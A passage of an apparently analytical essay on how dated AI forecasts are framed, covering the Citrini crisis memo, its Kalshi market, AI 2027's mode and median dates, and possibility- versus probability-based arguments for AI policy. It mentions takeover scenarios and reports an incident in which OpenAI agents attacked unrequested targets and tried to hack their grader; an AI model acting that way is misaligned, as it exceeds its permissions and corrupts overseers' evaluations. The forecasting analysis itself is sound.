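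Someone who claims only that a crisis could happen can accept all of this. Flight's second kind of argument is more damaging because it concerns whether the story makes sense. If measured output rises, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too, so output can't surge while total demand collapses. In Citrini's scenario, real GDP is falling by the second quarter of 2027, which avoids the contradiction for that period. But its fictional analysts still say in June 2028 that "the output is still there", without explaining who is buying it.

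Krugman also rejected the economics. When AI cuts costs, he argued, prices fall and people whose jobs are safe can afford to buy more, which offsets the spending cuts of those who lose out. He allowed that if the losers were deep in debt, they might cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs, but he saw no evidence of this. The memo's chain of software loans, insurers and mortgages describes that exception, so he and Citrini disagree mainly about how much damage the debt would do.

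Flight and Citrini also draw different lessons from past technologies. Flight asks whether Microsoft Office replaced office workers or helped them. Citrini argues that earlier technologies created new jobs that only people could do, whereas AI keeps improving at the jobs people would move to.

Lichtenberg reports that Robert Armstrong of the *Financial Times* and the economist Tyler Cowen were closer to Citadel's side, though Armstrong thought a gentler version of the story had some merit. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky had written to him about the "Engels' pause", a period of early British industrialisation when output per person rose and wages stagnated. The pause was much like the memo's shift of income from workers to owners, but it doesn't require a crash. Li, in *How to Read "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" as a Leader*, accepted the preface's account of the memo and recommended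 it as a stress test. She thought the memo compressed 10 to 20 years of possible change into a few.

### A price for the Citrini scenario

On 25 February, three days after the memo, the prediction market Kalshi opened trading on whether "the Citrini scenario" would happen before July 2028, according to Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?*, which tracks the market. Each contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of roughly 30%. According to a Kalshi article in March, the market's probability had risen from about 10% when trading began to over 30%, with more than $14 million traded. Solflare, another site that lists the contract, showed 27% in May and 31% in June.

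The article describes the scenario as five crises, including protesters occupying technology companies' campuses and AI agents taking over the work of intermediaries. It then says that three of "those outcomes" must occur, but the list that follows contains five economic statistics, with no mention of AI.

| Kalshi's condition (any three needed) | Figure in the memo |
|---|---|
| Unemployment above 10% | 10.2% |
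| S&P 500 more than 30% below its close on the day the market opened | About 4,960, if the peak was 8,000 |
| Zillow's home price index down more than 10% in a year in one of six cities | San Francisco down 11% |
| Workers' share of gross domestic income below 50% | 46% of GDP |
| Consumer prices lower than a year earlier | None given |

The memo's scenario meets the first, third and fourth conditions, so the contract would pay out, but only just. The unemployment figure comes out on 30 June 2028, the last day that counts, and the analysts in the story had expected 9.9%. The fall in shares might not qualify, because Citrini measures it from a peak in October 2026 and Kalshi from February. An index at 4,960 would meet Kalshi's condition only if it had closed above about 7,086 on the day the market opened. The full rules could settle some details differently, since Kalshi's *Rules Summary*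 warns that such summaries omit part of the text.

The contract would also pay out in futures that have nothing to do with the memo. Suppose Kalshi had opened the same market in October 2007. Over the next two years, the S&P 500 lost more than half its value, home prices in Phoenix fell by far more than 10% in a year, and consumer prices dropped below their level of a year earlier. Three conditions would have held without AI, even though unemployment peaked at exactly 10.0%. The income condition is also easier to meet than it looks. Employees' pay and benefits were just over 51% of gross domestic income in 2024, so a fall of two percentage points would meet it, whereas Citrini imagines a fall of ten points on a different measure.

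AI could also throw millions of professionals out of work and the contract could still pay nothing, if unemployment stopped at 9.5% and share prices held up. Kalshi's traders are pricing a class of outcomes with clear boundaries, which the memo lacked, but that class is severe American downturns, whatever their cause. A trader could pay 30 cents for the contract while believing that ordinary recessions accounted for 20 of them. When Kalshi's article reports a 30% chance of the "Citrini scenario", it gives a story that originally had no probability the probability of a different event.

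### Who is responsible for the misreading

Citrini has a good defence. It put a clear disclaimer at the top, and readers like Li had no trouble with it. Kahn thought unlikely scenarios were well worth writing, and fewer people would write them if they had to answer for every bad headline. The misreading hurt the firm too. In April, Citrini Research (2026) remarked that its hypothetical scenarios had brought it death threats, "only *semi*-credible ones".

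But Citrini also sells investment ideas, and promises subscribers that they will "never have to ask 'what's the trade?'" People who read it for trades will reasonably expect a story about which shares collapse to reflect some view of the odds. The memo's closing lines leave the fiction and address readers in February 2026. Van Geelen and Shah are "certain" that some of what they describe won't happen and "equally certain" that machine intelligence will continue to accelerate, and they say the premium on human intelligence will narrow. These forecasts directly follow a crash that Citrini is supposedly not forecasting. Presenting the crash as a scenario also protects the firm's reputation, because readers will remember that Citrini described it if it happens, and the firm never predicted it if it doesn't.

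The preface makes clear that Citrini wasn't predicting the crisis, so editors who called it a prediction were wrong. But it leaves unclear how likely Citrini thought the crisis was, because "left tail risk" could mean 1% or 15%. An investor deciding whether to sell DoorDash needed to know which, and so did anyone wondering whether 10 cents was a fair price for Kalshi's contract. Van Geelen and Shah could have told them in one sentence, even with a range as wide as "between 2% and 10%".

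## Mode, median or illustration: how dated AI narratives are framed

An author who thinks AI might transform the economy in 2027, in 2035 or never still has to set her story in one year. Readers can't tell from the plot what she means that year to represent.

The choice of framing matters most when the possible dates have a long late tail. A future AI milestone can't arrive before today, but it can take decades or never come. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, also expects computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in later years, which would lengthen the tail by stretching out any delay.

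Suppose that in early 2025 an author holds the following (invented) view of when AI will outperform top experts at nearly everything.

| Period | Chance in that period | Chance by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| 2030 | 10% | 62% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 82% |
| Later or never | 18% | |

Suppose a forecaster is writing a story in which an AI milestone arrives. If the story shows her most likely year, she sets it in 2027, although she thinks there is only a 25% chance that the milestone will have arrived by then. If it shows her median, she sets it in 2029. If she wants a date by which she is about 80% sure the milestone will have arrived, she sets it in 2035. She can't use an average date, because she gives some chance to the milestone never arriving. She can also choose an early year to illustrate a danger,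 without claiming that the year is likely.

Her view can shift a good deal without changing the mode. If she moves five percentage points from each of 2028, 2029 and 2030 to "later or never", her most likely year is still 2027, but her median becomes about 2031.

### AI 2027 and its year

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is the best-known dated story about AI. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. In it, AI agents improve steadily until a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates coding in early 2027. OpenBrain's AIs then speed up their own development and within about a year reach superintelligence, meaning they are far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing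 against China, and AIs with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, it slows down for a few months and its AIs turn out to be safe.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes its scenario as a "best guess" and its goal as "predictive accuracy", but also says that the scenario shows one of many possible futures. Its first footnote adds that the authors' median dates were somewhat later than the story's and that the story depicts "something like our mode".

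Alexander explained the choice of year more openly in *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, which he subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the project began but had moved to 2028 by publication. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and also because "it would be annoying to change". The other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means there is about a one in five chance that things go at least that fast.

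Those descriptions are consistent, since the most likely year can come well before the median. But most people who hear that a year is someone's best guess will assume the person expects the event by then. Kokotajlo sometimes encouraged this assumption. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), an opinion column, quotes him predicting AIs "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". He has since said that he explained the difference between mode and median to the journalist Kevin Roose in an interview about the scenario.

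The two endings don't show uncertainty about the date, because they share the same story until late 2027. Eli Lifland, another author, said in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the team added the second ending partly to avoid seeming too confident in the first. A third version in which AI stalled until 2035 would have done the same for the timing, though it would have been a lot of work.

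### Was choosing the mode misleading?

In an online discussion, one reader asked why the team had picked 2027 when Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. He would have chosen 2029 or 2030, and found it a bit disingenuous to use the most likely year. He also worried that if 2027 passed quietly, people would say that these forecasters were always wrong and might ignore the warning.

A co-author replied that using the mode was fine as long as it lay roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the team was open about it. He admitted that they chose it partly because they had written the story around Kokotajlo's median and changing a nearly finished draft by a year would have been hard work. Kokotajlo similarly said that he had considered moving the story back a year but thought this would not change any of its implications, and that he had not expected people to make so much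 of the difference.

Other participants defended the choice of an early date. One argued that forecasters may have a duty to warn people about a serious danger that could come much sooner than they expect, even if it probably will not.

The co-author's test for the mode is sensible, and by Alexander's estimate 2027 passed it. But readers can misunderstand a plausible story, and disclosure in a footnote does little for someone who only hears the title. The defence also makes the choice sound more deliberate than it was. The year 2027 entered the draft as a median and became a mode when Kokotajlo's estimate moved. It was only ever Kokotajlo's median. According to the record of past forecasts that Lifland later published, his was 2038 in January 2024, when he began the first draft.

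The worry about credibility is harder to judge. An author who dates the event to her median year still has about a 50% chance of seeing that year pass without it. Choosing a later year lowers the risk of embarrassment but gives readers less information about how soon they might have to act.

### The likeliest next step

A commenter in the same discussion compared the scenario to planning a project. He might estimate six months for the whole project, but if he wrote out the steps, they would add up to four months, because the estimate for each step leaves out delays he can't foresee individually. This is a general problem with writing a story by asking what is most likely to happen next.

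Suppose superhuman AI requires four breakthroughs, one after another, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking two. An author who chooses the likelier duration every time writes a story in which the breakthroughs take four years in total. The chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%.

| Total time | Chance | Chance of finishing by then |
|---|---|---|
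| 4 years | 13% | 13% |
| 5 years | 35% | 48% |
| 6 years | 35% | 82% |
| 7 years | 15% | 97% |
| 8 years | 3% | 100% |

The median is six years, and the most likely totals are five and six years, which are equally likely. So the author chose the most likely option at every step but did not find the most likely date. Her four-year story is the most likely single sequence, and any particular sequence with one delay has a lower probability of about 9%. But any of the four steps could be the late one, and the four sequences with one delay are together much more likely than the story without delays.

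Some forecasting models have the same problem. Lifland distinguishes the median of a model's simulations from the date the model gives when every input is set to its median, and notes that the two sometimes differ considerably. In the example, the median time for each breakthrough is one year, so using the four medians as inputs gives four years instead of six.

The method also leaves out surprises. In his interview, Lifland imagines a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. An author who writes month by month will always leave it out, yet the chance of at least one such event over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is about 63%. Lifland says the team tried to avoid a story that was too normal and probably should have included more strange events, though critics could have called each one implausible.

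When a scenario chooses between categories, the "most likely" one depends on how the author divides the options. Suppose AIs have a 40% chance of ending up with the goals their makers intended, and a 15% chance of each of four different sets of bad goals. The intended goals are the most likely single outcome, but there is a 60% chance that the AIs end up with bad ones. *AI 2027* first decided whether the AIs would be misaligned and then picked a specific bad goal. Lifland recalls giving that goal a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

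*AI 2027* was not simply a chain of the most likely steps. It was written one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped and restarted, and the result was compared with the team's separate estimates of when AI would reach each milestone. That comparison provides some check on the overall date, but it can't make the detailed story likely, because each added detail lowers the probability of the whole.

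### Old mode, new median

By the end of 2025 the authors had a new forecasting model and later dates. The *Guardian* reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". *Inc.* reported that he had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 and was now changing his mind, although people survive until 2030 even in the bleaker ending of *AI 2027*.

Lifland replied in January 2026 with the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. He objected that the articles had treated 2027 as a confident prediction, and that several had compared the old mode with a new median, or with the new model's output with every input set to its median. Some had also mistaken the dates on the model's website for Kokotajlo's, although the site showed Lifland's settings by default.

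The table shows the medians that the two men reported for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft begins) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

A journalist who compared the 2027 in the title with December 2030 would have reported a delay of about three and a half years. Kokotajlo's median had moved by only about two and a half years, and the extra year came from comparing two different statistics. Confusing Kokotajlo's median with Lifland's would have made the delay look much longer, because the two were four years apart.

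Lifland acknowledged that the comparison was tricky because the team had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The team changed the website's default settings. In November 2025 it had also added a note at the start of *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been the most likely year and that the medians were later. The note would have been more useful in April 2025, though the headlines might have appeared anyway.

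Newspapers have continued to omit the statistic behind a date. Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a Turkish article about Kokotajlo, has a headline saying that "it will begin in 2028", but the text reports that he gives superintelligence about a 50% chance by 2029 and expects mass unemployment to start between 2028 and 2030. The headline writer seems to have used only the earliest year of the unemployment range.

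Presenting the scenario as the mode also affects how readers should grade it. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they had forecast were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August they put it at 70–90%. Kokotajlo had expected progress to be slower than in the scenario. AGI arrives in mid-2027 in the scenario, but his median at publication was mid-2028, which implied progress at about 70% of the scenario's pace. Lifland's median of 2031 implied less than 40%. These figures are rough because progress needn't be steady, but they suggest that actual progress was close to what Kokotajlo expected and well ahead of what Lifland expected.

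### The medians return to 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved their AGI medians about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033 respectively, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April. AI coding had progressed faster than they expected.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved the dates slightly earlier again and changed what they mean. Until then they had not been clear about whether their forecast allowed for a deliberate slowdown in AI, and some had assumed it did and others that it didn't. They decided to forecast only what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. A date that assumes no slowdown can't be later than one that allows for it, so the August figures are not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

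The biggest change came in November. After spending time inside Anthropic with access to non-public information, METR concluded that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of this by November had been less than 4%.

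All the authors now think that a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI, will probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's median had been about 2030. For AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, the authors give chances of between 35% and 65% before 2028, so their medians fall on either side of the end of 2027. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the authors are urging one. Nineteen months after publication, their medians are close to the year in the title.

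There are good reasons to treat the new dates cautiously. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, and that they are quite uncertain how to interpret it. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn of possible errors in their modelling. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points to data from inside OpenAI showing that between June and October the length of real tasks AI could complete grew much more slowly than in *AI 2027*. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. He agrees that dates should move earlier, but worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility.

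In a year and a half, Kokotajlo's median went from 2028 to the end of 2030 and then to around the end of 2027. Anyone who planned around his most recent median would have had to change the plan several times, but a range from 2027 to the mid-2030s would have included every median he and Lifland gave after publication.

### What other dated stories claim

Kokotajlo had already written a dated story, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021). He described AI year by year, taking each year's events as given when he wrote the next, and aimed for the most realistic account he could. The story ends in 2026, before AGI arrives; his median for AGI at the time was about 2029. The year in the title is therefore when the story ends, not a forecast of a breakthrough.

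The dating errors in that story go against the expected bias towards early dates. Alexander, who admires the story, lists its mistakes, and both misdated events happened sooner than Kokotajlo wrote. The United States restricted chip exports in 2022 instead of 2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025. Two events prove little, but they show that an author can date events too late as well as too early.

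Other dated narratives don't give their author's own forecast. Josh Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) is an illustration of how a takeover could happen. Clymer told readers that it was not a prediction and that he did not expect progress to be so fast. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* works out what would have to happen by when for Anthropic's prediction to come true, then explains why its author thinks it won't. A reader who saw only the timeline could mistake it for the author's own view.

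The AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to hold back superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, explain that the plan is a proposal and "not a prediction of what will happen". Someone who knows only the two titles could easily mistake the new date for a thirteen-year delay in the team's forecast.

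A set of scenarios avoids some of this because it can put the same milestone in different years, so no one year has to represent the writers' view. The European think tank CFG, for example, wrote several stories about advanced AI with the help of outside experts. Readers of such a set may still take the middle story as the writers' view.

### What to tell the reader

A single dated story needs three short statements beside it. The first explains which statistic the date represents, such as "2027 is our most likely year". The second gives a range, such as the dates between which the author puts 80% of the probability. The third gives the probability that the event will happen by the date in the story. All three have to refer to the same milestone, since a superhuman AI researcher and an AI that can do everything may arrive years apart. The author also has to state whether the estimates assume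 that nobody slows AI down.

When AI 2027 came out in April 2025, it could have carried this note next to its title: "2027 is about our most likely year for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Our medians run from 2028 to the early 2030s, and we see roughly a one in five chance of it coming this soon." Almost all of this was already public, but in a footnote and a blog post.

Of the three figures, authors most often leave out the chance of an early arrival, though a government may need it most. Suppose two forecasters both have a median of 2030 for fast AI progress, but one gives a 25% chance that it comes by the end of 2027 and the other gives 5%. If the minister's loss table covers the period up to 2027, her break-even probability of 21.5% for heavy preparation lies between their figures. She should prepare heavily if she believes the first forecaster and modestly if she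 believes the second, but she could not tell from their medians that they disagreed.

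## Arguing for urgency about AI from possibility or from probability

A dated story about AI suggests how soon a government may have to act, but it doesn't show that the government should. People who want governments to act now usually argue either that a catastrophe is possible or that it is probable enough to be worth preventing. By a catastrophe they mostly mean that AI kills nearly everyone or leaves people permanently unable to control their future. The possibilistic argument does without any estimate of likelihood:

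1. An AI catastrophe is plausible.
2. It would be irreversible.
3. Governments should act now against any plausible and irreversible catastrophe.
4. So governments should act now against an AI catastrophe.

The probabilistic argument needs numbers, or at least rough ones:

1. An AI catastrophe has a probability of p.
2. It would do damage worth C.
3. p × C is greater than the cost of acting now.
4. Governments should act when the expected damage is greater than the cost of acting.
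5. So governments should act now.

Both arguments leave out whether the action would work. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 10,000 billion and has a probability of 1%, so the expected damage is 100 billion. A licensing scheme for AI companies that costs 20 billion but only lowers the probability to 0.9% prevents 10 billion of expected damage, so it isn't worth its cost, even though it costs less than the total expected damage. The third premise should compare the cost of acting with the fall in probability times C.

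The possibilistic argument comes from the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is weaker than the argument's third premise, because it rules out only one reason for delay, and only for cost-effective measures.

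The sociologist Lee Clarke gave the argument its name. In *Worst Cases* (2006), he contrasted probabilistic thinking, which asks how likely a disaster is, with possibilistic thinking, which asks what would happen if it occurred. He thought officials used low probabilities as a reason not to think about disasters at all. He wanted them to ask both questions, so his work gives little support to people who would ignore probability.

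### Plausible disasters on both sides

An argument from possibility also supports the opposite action. It is plausible that slowing AI down would let an authoritarian government build the most powerful systems first, and the result could be irreversible. By the same reasoning, governments should act now to prevent a slowdown. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has both worries. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls for slower progress, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the general objection in 2005 that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing.

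Defenders reply that a government can lift a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary, but nobody can reverse an extinction. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that the prospect of learning more later is an extra reason to avoid a step that cannot be undone. This is the best argument for caution that doesn't need a precise probability, but restrictions can do permanent harm too. If AI speeds up medicine, a delay could mean that people die who would otherwise have been saved. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

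A second problem is Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet in return for an enormous reward the next day. Suppose the wallet holds £100 and Pascal thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that the mugger will keep his word. If the mugger promises something worth £1,000 trillion, the offer has an expected value of £1,000, so Pascal should apparently accept. Someone who acts on bare possibility is even more vulnerable, because the mugger doesn't have to promise more to make up for the low probability.

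The usual defence is an evidence threshold, which means ignoring dangers that nobody has given good reason to believe in. This rules out alien invasions and the mugger, who offers only his word. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes a January 2026 essay in which Amodei complained of people who called for extreme actions "without having the evidence that would justify them". Mowshowitz thought this a caricature of people more worried than Amodei, but he didn't object to asking for evidence. When the danger of going too fast and the danger of going too slowly both meet the threshold, as they do in Amodei's own view, the minister still has to ask which is likelier.

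Forecasters' estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are far higher than one in a trillion, so an argument that uses them is not a Pascal's mugging. An argument for urgency becomes one if people multiply a tiny probability by the value of every life that might ever be lived, because any risk of extinction then outweighs everything else.

### What experts were asked

The published probabilities depend heavily on who answered and how the question was worded. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in 2022 in which AI experts and superforecasters tried to persuade each other. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and gave them different versions of its question. The table shows medians.

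| Who answered | What they estimated | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Future AI advances cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% |

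The last two answers can't both be right. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. The researchers who saw the narrower question probably found the outcome it described easier to imagine, as Morgan and Keith would have predicted. The 2023 questions also set no end date and counted outcomes in which everyone survives, so the answers aren't directly comparable with the 2022 figures.

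People quote such numbers even more loosely. Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a phrase that could cover anything from extinction to a dictatorship. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her figure was only 15%.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites a study in which a concerned group put the risk at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. He first describes the outcome as existential catastrophe and later as extinction, although the first term usually covers more. He thinks the disagreement comes partly from forcing everyone to give a single number. In his scheme, an expert divides 100% between certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance.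 An expert who answers 25%, 75% and 0% has evidence about the whole question. One who answers 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6% has almost none, but her evidence splits in the same one-to-three ratio, so she too might give a probability of 25%. Lohn wants policymakers to ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against, which would let them tell these two experts apart.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

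The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want governments to ignore probability estimates of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none works for this risk.

A forecaster can count past cases, as car insurers do, but she needs a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the one she is forecasting. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these is much help in estimating whether anyone will lose control of a superintelligent machine. Deaths caused by existing AI systems are no better a guide, as the blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. They would probably imply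 a very low risk of extinction, but only from today's technology.

A forecaster can instead use a theory to estimate a probability. Scientists estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, because physics connects an asteroid's size to how often one that size arrives. Nobody has a theory like this for technology and politics.

That leaves her own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave a probability of 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. Participants changed few minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

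Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good track record can show whom to trust. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%, telling them apart with confidence would take around 100 million forecasts with one common scoring rule and around a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who exaggerates rare dangers.

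This goes too far, because the result depends on asking mostly about events that are not rare. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be about 5%, so 300 questions are enough to cast serious doubt on her figures. Forecasters could run this test on questions about unlikely events that resolve within a year. But it would show only that she overestimates the chance of ordinary rare events, and she might still be right about AI.

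They also argue that scoring rules push estimates upwards. One rule gives an infinite penalty to someone who says 0% and is wrong, so a forecaster with a wide range of estimates does best to report a figure near the top of that range. This may explain why published figures look high, but it doesn't make them wrong for a minister's purposes. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, she should report the average, about 0.5%, which is also the right number for calculating the expected damage.

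Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument is harder to answer. A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and several experts' feeling that the risk is about 5% is a poor one. This matters most when the burden falls on particular people, such as developers who may no longer publish their models. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather governments adopt policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible.

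But Narayanan and Kapoor also reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI would raise it, and that a policy that suits a range of estimates should also work at the high end. The reader is right. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about restrictions also relies on a judgement of likelihood, and leaving out the number doesn't make that judgement more reliable.

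### Whether a low estimate is enough

Defenders of the probabilistic argument often answer that the exact figure doesn't matter, because even the sceptics' estimates justify action. This is true of cheap measures. The superforecasters' median estimate was a 0.38% chance of extinction, which means an expected 30 million deaths in a population of about 8 billion. A measure that cut the risk by a tenth would prevent an expected 3 million deaths. Even if the median were 100 times too high, the measure would prevent an expected 30,000 deaths, which would justify a good deal of safety testing.

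The case is less clear for measures with large downsides. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year would also cut the risk by a tenth, but that AI would otherwise have prevented a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths each year. (Both tenths are invented.) The delay would then lead to 6 million deaths that AI would have prevented. At the AI experts' median of 3%, the delay would be worthwhile because it would prevent 24 million expected deaths, but at the superforecasters' 0.38% it would not. The break-even probability is 0.75%, between the two groups' medians, so on these assumptions the case for delay depends on which group's estimate one accepts. Counting the lives of future generations as well would make the break-even probability much lower.

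In his newsletter, Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI companies, quoted a correspondent who also wants people to work out such thresholds before they argue about the probability of doom.

### The arguments in four documents

*AI 2027* argues for urgency from both possibility and probability. Its authors gave the story's pace roughly a one in five chance, which is a probabilistic reason to hurry. But they attached no probability to the ending in which AIs kill almost everyone, so readers learn how the catastrophe could happen and have to guess how likely it is.

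The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large international group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is closer to the scenario planners. It says that progress up to 2030 could slow down or stall, continue at its current rate, or accelerate sharply, and it treats all three courses as plausible without assigning them probabilities. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work, while those that wait for better evidence may act too late. It doesn't argue for urgency from either possibility or probability. Its description of the problem is fair, but a minister comparing the losses from each choice would still have no probabilities to weigh them by.

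Amodei's September 2026 essay argues from possibility but sets a threshold of evidence. His main evidence is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worries, without giving a probability, that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm "could be capable" of taking over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

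Whether Amodei needs a probability depends on which of his proposals a government is considering. Suppose the attack would do $300 billion of damage. If independent evaluators inside AI companies cost $100 million, they are worth having even if they lower the chance of the attack by only one in 3,000. If limits on the speed of progress cost companies and their customers $30 billion, the limits would have to lower that chance by ten percentage points to be worthwhile. (Both costs are invented.) The claim that the attack could happen is enough to justify the evaluators, but not the limits, unless the damage in later years would be much larger, as Amodei expects.

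He explains better than most writers why the action would work. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models can, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His view changed partly because the danger has grown and partly because delay has become more useful.

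Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster", because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This is a reason to give a separate probability for each policy, as the port's planners could for each level of fees, but Amodei says only that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Amodei's case for building AI at all depends on this claim about probability.

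The fourth document, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), discusses the possibility that AI systems take over AI research and compress years of progress into months. Its signatories include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. A summary of the same title by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) makes the possibilistic argument, saying that policymakers "urgently need to understand and prepare for this possibility". The signatories also appeal to irreversibility, warning that once an explosion starts, the window for action may close.

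The paper contains numbers, but they are conditional. According to Dong's *"AI教父"Hinton首篇RSI论文* (2026), a Chinese news article about it, the pace of progress depends on the returns to research effort. If these are above 1, each improvement in AI yields enough extra research to bring the next one sooner. Past data from three areas of AI research suggest values of about 1.2 to 1.9. If AI research became fully automated and the returns stayed that high, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, and a year's worth would then take about five weeks. The article's headline includes the five-week figure without either condition.

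InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek report, adds that the signatories consider an intelligence explosion uncertain, and that limited hardware, tasks that resist automation or diminishing returns could prevent one. A reader could turn this into a probabilistic argument. If she gives full automation within a few years a 50% chance, and then a 40% chance that none of the obstacles stops an explosion, she gets a 20% chance of an explosion. The signatories don't make such an estimate. Their less burdensome proposals, such as auditors inside companies and compulsory reports on how much research AI is doing, can be justified without one, but their proposed limits on the pace of progress need it much more.

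### A "weakly plausible" loss of control

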